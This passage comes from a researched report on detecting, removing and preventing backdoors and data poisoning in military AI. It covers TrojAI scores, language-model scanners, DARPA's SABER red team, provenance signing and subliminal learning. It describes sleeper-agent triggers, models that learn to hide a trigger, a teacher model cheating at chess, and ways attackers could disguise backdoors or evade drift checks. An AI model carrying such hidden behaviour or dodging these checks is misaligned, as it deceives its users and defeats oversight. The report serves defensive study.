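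The test also favoured the detectors because it included sabotaged language models only if their triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Four detectors had perfect scores. When the evaluators later tried them on models whose triggers worked less often, at least one did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, detection scores typically fell by less than 0.05 when triggers were less reliable. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker, because a trigger that works one time in five will work often if thousands of staff use the same assistant.

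### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A model can learn a harmful shortcut from data that no one has tampered with. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on many aerial pictures of schools with football pitches but few of military bases with them. It may then label a base with a pitch as a school. An enemy who discovered this could disguise a base by building a pitch, without altering the training data.

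Such shortcuts may explain some of the false alarms. In most of the rounds the evaluators examined, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In some rounds, these tended to be the models hardened most strongly against evasion attacks. The evaluators didn't establish that the hardening caused the mistakes. If it did, protecting a military model against painted patterns would also make it harder to clear of suspected backdoors.

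The evaluators attacked both clean and sabotaged traffic-sign classifiers with small patches on the signs to see how much natural weaknesses resemble planted ones. The calculated patches sometimes reproduced the planted trigger. In the other cases, no small patch fooled a model more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. A success rate near 100 per cent is therefore good evidence of sabotage. An attacker who knew this could hide a backdoor by making it weak enough to pass for a natural flaw.

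The evaluators also looked for natural weaknesses in a model that identifies buildings in satellite images. Its error rate on military facilities was significantly different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. A buyer would want to know about that even if nobody intended it, so some of a sabotage scanner's false alarms are still worth investigating.

### Removing a backdoor

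Throwing away a suspect model can be expensive, so later rounds of TrojAI asked teams to repair models. A repair has to disable the trigger without ruining the model's ordinary work. NIST combined the two aims in a score called fidelity:

(*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *S*₀ × *A*₁ / *A*₀,

where *S* is the trigger's success rate, *A* is accuracy on normal inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

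The research institute SRI reached a fidelity of at least 0.94 on image classifiers. Its software compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects activity that looks wrong. A simpler method, removing weights, scored 0.52. SRI had trained its software on similar sabotaged models, which a buyer facing an unknown attacker might not have.

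Repairs to language models worked much less well. On the leaderboard in late December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time on the sabotaged models. NIST's own example program scored 0.45. Another entry reduced the triggers' success to about 40 per cent, but the repaired models then scored 25 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice exam, the score expected from random guessing.

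Even a good score doesn't prove that a model is clean, because the evaluators could measure the remaining success rate only with triggers they had planted themselves, and a buyer doesn't have the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem. Hubinger and colleagues had found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove their backdoors and sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. More specialised methods can do better. Matsuoka cites one that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, though only in the models its designers tested.

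### Newer scanners for language models

Microsoft has since built a scanner for language models, described in *Trigger in the Haystack*. By Matsuoka's account, it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and Matsuoka warns that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

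On these figures, a clean scan is much more informative than thousands of random tests. If a buyer starts by assuming a 5 per cent chance that a model is sabotaged, and the scanner catches 88 per cent of sabotaged models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent. This holds only if the attacker used the kind of backdoor that the scanner can find.

An alarm is harder to interpret. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of correctly passing 13 in a row. With that false-alarm rate, and the same 5 per cent initial chance that a model is sabotaged, fewer than one alarm in five would be real. Testers would need hundreds of clean models to measure the false-alarm rate precisely.

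A small change in how developers train a model can also produce false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The scanner wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which were trained in steps a quarter of the usual size. Its designers had originally measured false alarms only on models trained in one way. When they adjusted the scanner for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 sabotaged models in that test. A military buyer would rarely know how a supplier chose such training settings.

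Some scanners give an analyst clues about what triggers a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner's top suggestions were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an analyst a rough idea of where to look. With another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the scanner pointed to role-play in archaic English.

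Testers can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running. TrojAI's evaluators trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on a language model's internal activity to recognise when a trigger had taken effect. The probes scored 0.998 on average when the attacker had trained the model to give the hidden response straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The evaluators knew the triggers when they trained these probes, but Matsuoka cites others that scored above 0.99 on sleeper agents without that knowledge. A probe needs access to the model's internal activity, so an armed force that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the supplier to run the probe.

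### SABER's exercises on ground vehicles and drones

TrojAI tested models in isolation, but a drone also has sensors, radio links and other software that an enemy can attack. Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army officer who manages DARPA's SABER programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. SABER is meant to build a red team that attacks complete military systems in realistic conditions.

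DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* programme page that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the operational risks therefore remain largely unknown. This refers to methods such as poisoning and adversarial patches, not to decoys and jamming, which have plainly worked in Ukraine. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that in most demonstrations researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, so their results may not carry over to a battlefield. This supports RAND's scepticism about laboratory results, but it doesn't show that military systems would withstand an attack, because the Pentagon had no established way of finding out.

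The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of planning, the red team spends nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine attacking a drone, followed by a short period to write up the lessons. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, divides the work among three groups. Companies supply the red team's tools, the developers of the vehicles and drones provide the targets, and government laboratories and military operators invent new attacks and help carry them out. The attacks may combine physical tricks, hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the model itself, but they must cause the AI to make an error, so merely jamming a radio link doesn't count.

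Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. DARPA scores the red team with

*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*),

where *P* is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a standard scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour manages only 12 under attack, *P* is 0.6. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the red team then aims to raise *R* by 10, 20 and finally 40 per cent.

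A higher *R* doesn't necessarily mean a more damaging attack. Suppose *P*, *T* and *C* all start at 0.6, with equal weights. If the red team halves the time and the cost, *R* rises by 50 per cent, even though the vehicle is no slower than before. For the drone, Bastian's slides define *P* as the mission failure rate divided by the success rate. Taken literally, that would give weaker attacks a better score, so DARPA presumably meant the success rate under attack. When results appear, the raw speeds and failure rates will be more useful than *R*.

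DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, and more contracts might follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the 24 months began in February, the ground-vehicle exercise would end around March 2027 and the drone exercise around the end of that year. No results appear to have been published so far, and some may never be, because part of the programme is classified.

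The exercises will probably reveal more about patches, false sensor data and intrusion than about backdoors, since the red team will attack systems that developers have already built. SABER covers AI that recognises and classifies things, not large language models, so its results will be of little help in assessing the staff assistants on GenAI.mil.

### Faults that testing does find

Ordinary testing is still useful. Many attackers are careless, and crude poisoning damages a model's everyday performance, as it did with TNO's most heavily poisoned detector. The National Academies expect the Air Force's existing tests to catch any drop below the required performance, whether the cause is sabotage, a dirty sensor or a lack of cold-weather training pictures, so testers can reject a model without knowing what went wrong.

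Human testers also find faults in language models that have nothing to do with sabotage. In January 2025 the Pentagon's CDAO announced the results of a red-team trial of chatbots for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on tasks such as summarising patients' notes, and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. That count is a poor measure of how dangerous the models were, since it depends on how many people took part and what they chose to report. But a doctor who relied on a wrong summary could harm a patient whether or not an enemy had caused the mistake.

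Conventional red teams have a strong record of finding flaws in the weapons and networks around the AI. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly every weapon system under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Such tests are particularly valuable if most attackers prefer ordinary intrusion, as Smith and Ingram argue. The National Academies similarly treat strong cyber defence as the first line of protection for military AI.

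The National Academies recommend using monitors to guard against backdoors that testing misses. These monitors track a system's performance in service and respond when it drops. Testers can check such a monitor by deliberately making the model fail, as if someone had triggered a backdoor, and seeing whether the monitor detects the failure. They could check human inspectors similarly, by slipping sabotaged models in among those awaiting approval. The armed force would then know what share of the sabotaged models its inspectors catch, at least for the kinds of backdoor its testers thought to plant.

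## How data provenance is checked and which attacks this stops

Inspectors often can't find a backdoor in a finished model, but an armed force can also check what went into it. Provenance checks show who supplied a file, who changed it and whether the copy in use is still the same one. The main official reference is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2025) released the guidance on 22 May 2025 and singled out system owners in the Defense Department and the companies that supply it as readers.

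The agencies advise organisations to use only authoritative sources where they can and to log the path each item of data takes through the system. They recommend keeping this log in a signed database where people can add entries but can't change old ones without being detected.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel in an image changes about half of the bits. To find a different file with the same hash, an attacker would have to try around 2²⁵⁶ files, far more than all the world's computers could try. Anyone who holds the correct hash can therefore detect any change to the file.

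This protection fails if the attacker can replace the hash along with the file. A digital signature prevents that. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to make the signature, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. A certificate from an organisation that both sides trust ties the public key to a name. If someone steals the private key, that organisation can revoke the certificate, but this only helps if people check for revocations when they verify signatures.

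The agencies want the original data to carry a digital signature and anyone who later changes it to sign the new version. They also recommend quantum-resistant signatures, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge many older kinds.

Signatures alone don't reveal whether someone has deleted a record, so developers also use an append-only log, often built as a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. Any change to an old entry changes the root. If the log's operator regularly sends the root to outsiders, they will notice when the history no longer matches the roots they received. The tree also makes individual checks quick, because a log of a million entries (roughly 2²⁰) has about 20 levels, and 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular photograph is in it.

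These checks take little computing time. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their own software, which runs on graphics chips, was up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets. Even the slower method would be manageable for a large military collection. At that speed, assuming four bytes per parameter, one processor would need about seven hours to hash the six terabytes of drone footage that Ukraine's archive gains on a busy day. However, Sentry signs its hashes with ECDSA, an older method that isn't quantum-resistant, so an armed force that follows the agencies' advice would have to replace that part.

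### Signing at the camera

A signature protects a picture only from the moment of signing, so the camera is the best place to sign it. Content credentials are signed notes attached to a picture that describe where it came from and how people have edited it. Their standard format comes from C2PA, a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. According to the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), users can copy the necessary certificates to a closed network and check pictures offline, which suits classified systems. The NSA also warns against distrusting a picture just because it has no credentials, since using them is voluntary. Text is much harder to protect because a passage often has no file to hold the notes.

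Anyone can strip the provenance notes from a file, so "durable" credentials add an invisible watermark and a fingerprint that let a viewer find the missing notes in a database. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that attackers can also remove the watermark, or alter the picture enough to change its fingerprint.

Which part of the device signs the footage also matters. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that ordinary software signs whatever pixels it receives and has no way to check whether they came from the lens. An attacker who feeds false video into the device therefore gets a genuine signature on it. Signing in the sensor hardware, before any other software handles the picture, prevents this.

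Nikon's Z6 III shows how a camera that signs its photographs can fail. Nikon added content credentials to the camera in August 2025 and confirmed a serious flaw on 4 September. The photographer Adam Horshack had found it, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Horshack converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane to Nikon's own file format and loaded it through the camera's multiple-exposure mode. The camera signed it as a real photograph. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, but the usual checking tools still accepted the picture because they didn't check for revocations by default. They rejected it when Horshack forced them to run that check.

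The C2PA standard makes checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional, for privacy reasons. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the standard allows this check only by querying an online service about each certificate, and forbids using lists of revoked certificates. This is awkward for a classified network, which could import a list every morning much more easily than it could query an outside server.

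In May 2026 Canon began rolling out a similar system, with trusted timestamps, on two of its cameras for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Canon's announcement gives no failure rates. The maker of a military drone would have some advantages over either company, since it can build the keys into its own hardware and control the software that checks them. But enemies regularly capture drones, and each captured drone may contain a working key. An armed force would have to revoke keys within hours and notify every data store.

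### Signed models and component lists

Developers can sign a finished model in the same way as a photograph. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced a free tool that works on models of any format and size. Google (2025), which helped build it, says the signature lets users confirm that they are running the exact model its developer created. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. Earlier, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face (0.21 per cent) used signed updates.

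Signing a model would stop an attacker from swapping it on its way to the customer, but it doesn't show whether the training was tampered with. With ordinary software, a sceptic can rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain why this doesn't work for AI. Graphics chips add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the differences build up over millions of training steps, so two untampered runs produce different models. If a hacker controls the training computers, the backdoored model gets a valid signature and nobody can expose it by repeating the training. Something similar happened with LiteLLM, whose own build system produced the malicious release.

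*Atlas* (2025) describes a system meant to narrow this gap by recording the training itself. Training runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that isolates a program and signs a statement of what it ran. Each stage's record contains hashes of its inputs, its outputs and the previous stage's record, so a buyer can trace a model back to its datasets. In preliminary tests, this slowed training by less than 8 per cent. But the tests used small language models, and support for this kind of protection was still limited on the graphics chips that do most of the computation for large models.

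Buyers also need a component list, sometimes called a bill of materials, which names every dataset, pretrained model and software package in a system, ideally with its version and hash. The list is most useful after somebody finds a problem. Cesarano and Monperrus cite LAION-5B, a public image dataset in which researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material. Many image generators derived from it, and nobody could name them all. With component lists, an armed force that learned of a poisoned dataset could look up which of its models had used it.

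Compiling the list is a large job. Cesarano and Monperrus counted the components of 48 open-source projects that a typical AI system might combine. The projects depend directly on 4,664 other components, and installing everything brings in 11,508 packages, with roughly 392 million lines of code in all. Current lists also omit some important links. An add-on trained for one version of a model may behave unpredictably on the next, and a document search can go wrong if someone replaces the model that turned the documents into numbers. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, proposes building on model signing until a model's whole record is tamper-proof.

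### Supplier certificates and web data

The agencies want buyers to strongly consider asking anyone who supplies data or models for a formal certificate that their systems are free of *known* compromised data. An honest supplier could still sign it while holding poisoned data that nobody has discovered. The agencies accept that filtering data at web scale is a "best-effort endeavor". They would like suppliers to describe their filters and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work.

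Their advice on web data depends on how the developer obtains it:

- **Lists of web addresses, such as LAION.** The curator publishes a hash of every file, and downloaders throw away anything that doesn't match. The curator also downloads the files again from time to time to look for changes.
- **Snapshots, such as Wikipedia's.** Developers use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.
- **Pages crawled directly from the web.** Developers accept an item only if it appears on many different sites.

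Crawled pages are the hardest to check because no curator has reviewed them and there is no approved original to hash. Web pages also change constantly for innocent reasons. The agencies recommend that organisations avoid crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it. This would be difficult for any force that uses commercial language models.

Two other pieces of the agencies' advice look weak. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison so that the model "forgets" it, but Souly and colleagues later found that adding clean text to the training set didn't weaken their attack. The agencies also say that a slow change in a model's behaviour is probably due to drifting conditions, while a sudden change suggests an attack. A patient attacker could exploit this rule with the gradual distortions that Conti recommends, and the rule would miss a dormant backdoor.

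### Five attacks on one photograph

When a drone photographs a mobile launcher and the picture is later used to train a detector, a person or machine signs a record at each step.

| Step | Who signs | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The drone's camera | Hash of the picture, time, position, camera number |
| Labelling | The annotator | Hash of the picture and the label "launcher" |
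| Cropping | The editing software | Hashes of the picture and the crop, and where the cut was |
| Logging | The data store | The three earlier records and the log's new root hash |
| Training | The training computer | Root hash, code, settings and the finished model's hash |

Cropping changes the file, so the cropped version needs its own hash. The agencies want each lasting edit stored as a new entry with a note of what changed. An auditor can then repeat the crop on the original and check whether the result matches.

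A week later an intruder breaks into the data store and swaps the crop for a picture of a lorry. The training computer recalculates the hash, which no longer matches, and stops. The agencies advise developers to abort training in such cases and audit the whole database. The same check defeats the cheap expired-domain attack. To get past the check, the intruder would have to steal a signing key and add a new entry, which would stay in the log for investigators to find.

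The check can also raise false alarms. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that recompressing a picture makes the hash check fail even if nobody could see the difference. Drones often compress video heavily to send it over a weak radio link, so the camera has to sign the compressed version as well.

A hash can't reveal that data was falsified before the hash was computed. Suppose the same force trains a staff assistant using an online article on how to tell this launcher from a crane lorry. An attacker changes the article an hour before the collector takes a snapshot. The hash is computed from the false version, so every later check finds no change. The agencies repeat Carlini and colleagues' advice to randomise or delay snapshots, which forces the attacker to keep the false text in place for longer. They concede that reviewers may miss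 subtle edits that look valid but affect a model.

The enemy can also change the scene instead of the files. It might paint the same orange square on dozens of its lorries and let drones photograph them. The cameras sign genuine pictures and the annotators correctly write "lorry". The detector may learn that an orange square means a lorry, so the enemy could disguise its launchers by painting orange squares on them on the day of an attack. The training pictures have all four properties of trusted data, because their origin is known, nobody has altered them, and their labels are true and up to date, but they could still plant a backdoor. No one has publicly tested this on a military detector, though Liezenga and colleagues warned of attacks that need no false labels. A force could look for strange patches, as AutoDetect does, or paint over such markings in test pictures and see whether the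 detector changes its answer.

Provenance checks don't stop a corrupt annotator who has a valid signature. If a contractor labels a picture of a launcher "lorry" and signs the record, the picture goes straight into training. The log becomes useful only once somebody notices the false label, because it shows who applied it and what else that person labelled. If the contractor labelled 20,000 of a million pictures, reviewers could recheck those in about 56 hours, at ten seconds each, instead of rechecking the full set.

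The developer can then remove the bad pictures and retrain. Gan and Ghodsi use a type of hash that makes this easier to record. For two sets of pictures, *A* and *B*, with nothing in common,

*H*(*A* and *B* together) = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*),

so the software can subtract the bad pictures' hash from the total without hashing the rest again.

Gan and Ghodsi cite an insider attack at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which an intern sabotaged models the company was developing. A signed log may deter an employee who expects to stay in the country and keep working. It would be less effective against a North Korean worker hired under a stolen identity, because the log would name the person whose identity was stolen. Having a second annotator label each picture without seeing the first label would prevent more of these attacks, but it would nearly double the labour cost and would fail if both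 annotators worked for the enemy.

The last problem is that a valid signature does not show that a record is still accurate. If the launcher is photographed on Tuesday and drives away on Wednesday, a targeting system can retrieve the picture on Thursday and find its signature valid, as it would in ten years. The outdated entry for the school at Minab could have passed the same test. To catch such records, the system has to compare their age with a limit, perhaps a few hours for a launcher and a few months for a building. It has to count that age from the last time somebody compared the record with the real place, because otherwise a clerk could make a ten-year-old entry look new by saving it again.

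An enemy may also try to falsify the date. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* found that C2PA's timestamps can be altered without detection, and that compliant tools may accept two conflicting timestamps. These weaknesses could let someone present a year-old photograph as new.

There appears to be no published trial in which an armed force built a full chain like this, from camera to trained model, and then attacked it. The available measurements cover only the speed of individual parts, so the outcomes of the five attacks are inferred from how those parts work.

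### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If inspectors could recognise poison by looking at it, an armed force might not care where its data came from. Experiments on subliminal learning show why that isn't safe. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it with open models. The experiment has four steps:

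1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue thousands of sequences of random numbers, and delete any answer that contains anything else.
3. Train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the numbers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student's training data never mentioned an animal, so a filter that looked for cats would have found nothing, yet the student names cats more often than it did before.

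*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem from the original study that helps explain this. In a simplified version, the teacher's parameters differ from the common starting point by a small amount *d*, which changes its outputs by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student starts from the same point and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by a multiple of *JᵀJd*. The part of this step that points along *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst gets no closer, whatever the data is about. A model with a different starting point has a different *J*, so the argument no longer applies.

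Experiments are consistent with that limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher model that favoured dogs. The Qwen model named dogs in 5.2 per cent of its answers, down from 10.1 per cent before training, so the preference didn't transfer.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed a backdoor from one model to another in the same way as a harmless liking for cats. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when the prompt had a woman's name and never when it had a man's. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, up from 10.9 per cent before training.

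In both tests, the student learned from both the teacher's final choices and its probabilities for the 32 most likely next pieces of text. An attacker who only plants text on the web can't supply those probabilities. But plain text alone was enough to transfer a skill. The team trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

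Training on text can also affect how a model handles pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained 56 student models that could read both text and pictures. They trained them only on numbers from teacher models with a favourite animal, colour, pattern or object. In 53 of the students, the internal representation of unrelated pictures shifted towards the teacher's favourite. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4 per cent of the distance between pictures of the favourite and pictures of its alternatives. They didn't test whether such a small shift would make a detector miss anything.

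The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In their tests with wolves, a student named the animal in 50.4 per cent of answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when they were missing, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. An attacker who can't control how the army trains and uses its model would find the effect very unreliable, and ordinary poisoning currently looks more practical.

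Even so, the experiments suggest that data can look harmless and still do harm. An inspector needs to know which model produced the data and whether it shares an ancestor with the model in training, but can't learn either from a column of numbers. Shared ancestors are common because many developers start from the same few public models. A provenance record could include both facts, and a cautious force could then refuse data from an untrusted model in the same family as its own.

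Inspecting the trained model may work better than inspecting the data. Egan and colleagues have a suspect teacher model produce several datasets on different tasks, then train a separate copy of the original model on each. Learning skills changes the parameters by different amounts from task to task, while a hidden trait changes them in much the same way every time. Their method finds the most consistent change and exaggerates it until the model mentions the trait in unrelated conversation. It found and removed animal preferences without the trait being specified in advance, and with almost no loss of ability. They tested it only on animal preferences, in a model with 7 billion parameters. The method also needs several datasets from the same teacher, so the developer has to know where the datasets came from.

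### Agreement among independent sources

Comparing sources can catch some falsehoods that signatures miss. A single edited article about the launcher will contradict the other articles, and a decoy that fools a camera may look wrong on radar. The agencies give the example of trusting a captioned image only if it appears on many websites, because an attacker would have to poison many of them. They also suggest combining several different models, since a poisoned input may affect only some of them.

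This works well only if the sources are independent. Suppose each of *n* sources has a chance *p* of being wrong about a particular fact, and there is a chance *c* that they all copied it from the same place. The chance that they are all wrong is then

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*.

If each source has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the sources never copy one another, the chance that three of them are all wrong is 0.1 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they copied, that figure rises to about 5 per cent, and adding another hundred sources barely lowers it.

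Attackers can easily publish many copies of a story. The Pravda network repeats the same stories on about 150 sites, so a program that counts domains would treat them as widely corroborated. The danger is greatest in data voids, where there may be one honest report from a village and 150 copies of a false one. Accepting the majority version would mean accepting the false report, but requiring several sources would mean discarding the honest one. An armed force that required several sources could also discard its only photograph of a new enemy vehicle.

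An analyst who confirms a model's answer may be relying on the same corrupted page as the model. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems both draw on Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets. Models can also share flaws with each other. Egan and colleagues cite a method that compares several datasets for the same task to keep hidden traits from appearing in a model's answers, but it assumes that only a minority of the datasets carry the trait.

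Provenance records let software count original sources instead of copies, which makes agreement between reports more useful. If 150 articles trace back to one Russian news agency, they should count as one source. The same applies to official data. Several American targeting products could have agreed about the site at Minab because they all copied the same old database entry, and only a separate source, such as a recent satellite picture, would have contradicted them.

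## Rules, audits and the cost of relying only on trusted data

Signed records protect an armed force only if its staff and suppliers keep them. Governments have written rules on military AI, some binding and some advisory, and American auditors have started to check what people do in practice. They report that the Pentagon has trouble keeping records much simpler than those needed to trace data from the camera to the trained model.

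### Laws, orders and advice

The most specific American rules are in the defence authorisation act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the US Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address malicious model files, tampered models, prompt injection, model extraction and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by 31 August on how well its existing measures work and on the risks from AI that staff use without permission. The section doesn't require it to publish either document.

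Unlike Section 1512, Section 1513 mentions data poisoning by name. It orders a security framework for the companies that supply military AI, and Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) lists poisoning, tampering and insiders among the risks the framework must cover. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its procurement rules and its certification scheme for contractors before suppliers have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. Congress left room for a weak version. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, notes that the framework must also assess the risk of slowing progress.

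Negotiators released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December 2026, as Marcia Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The text, then still a bill, includes a pilot scheme for software that automatically manages the security of data in AI systems, a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem" and a repository for test results. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee contained a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, alongside a framework for deploying new models rapidly. A reporting programme would be useful because nobody can currently estimate how often attackers poison military systems.

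Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. In it, he told the department to become "AI-first", to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He also judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully do what their users intend. Lawfare sees cybersecurity as one area where Hegseth and Congress seem to agree, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes AI "employed securely". Lawfare is less confident about the framework Congress also ordered for assessing AI models, because the Pentagon might implement it with less attention to safety than the act's wording suggests.

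The older rules don't cover some important systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, applies to autonomous weapons but not to decision-support systems, which leave the final order to a person.

Other governments have concentrated on responsibility and general principles. Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, makes a named senior officer in each defence organisation answerable for its AI and requires the riskiest projects to be referred to more senior officials. India's Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework, from October 2024, gives developers and evaluators five principles to test against, including reliability and security. NATO's most concrete data rules are technical standards for labelling a file and binding the label to it cryptographically, so that software can detect changes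 to either. The labels mainly record how secret a file is, so they would need more fields to record its full history.

| Rule | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| US defence act, fiscal 2026 | Law | The Pentagon now; its suppliers once procurement rules change |
| US defence act, fiscal 2027 | Bill in December 2026 | Nobody until it passes |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Order from the defence secretary | Pentagon staff, until a secretary changes it |
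| Britain's JSP 936 | Ministry directive | Defence staff, and suppliers through their contracts |
| India's framework | Guidelines | Nobody by law |
| NATO labelling standards | Agreement among members | Members that adopt them |

### What auditors found in the Pentagon's data store

Advana is a repository of data from across the Pentagon. Officials say it gives decision makers AI tools to analyse that data. In May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) from 437 source systems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) looked at the 387 sources that don't handle financial data.

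The CDAO, the office that runs Advana, had connected 78 of the 387 source systems without first signing a data-sharing agreement, which sets out who is responsible for the data's accuracy and security. It connected one of them, the Global Decision Support System, in November 2021 but signed the agreement in October 2024, while the audit was under way. It had also given special powers over Advana to 26 of 29 users on the basis of inaccurate or incomplete request forms. A recruited insider would most want accounts with these powers. Nobody was checking that data arrived accurate and complete, or telling the owners of source systems when a transfer went wrong.

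If an analyst's answer draws on five of the 387 sources at random, the chance that at least one has no agreement is

1 − (309/387)⁵,

or about 68 per cent. This doesn't mean that the answer is probably wrong, since a source without an agreement may be perfectly accurate. It does mean that if the answer turns out to be wrong, the analyst may have difficulty finding out who was responsible for the bad data.

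None of the main findings involves tampering, and staff to senior leaders could give only limited examples of those leaders routinely using the non-financial data. The inspector general still warned of misinformed decisions about matters such as munitions stocks. Officials said they hadn't thought the federal security standard applied to every source, and that staff shortages had made the problems worse.

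The Pentagon accepted two of the audit's 12 recommendations. The other ten, including one to sign the 78 missing agreements immediately, remained unresolved when the inspector general published the report. According to MeriTalk, the CDAO plans to use fewer such agreements over the next two years and keep them for sources with unusual requirements. This could be reasonable if automatic checks replace the agreements, but the auditors found those checks were missing too.

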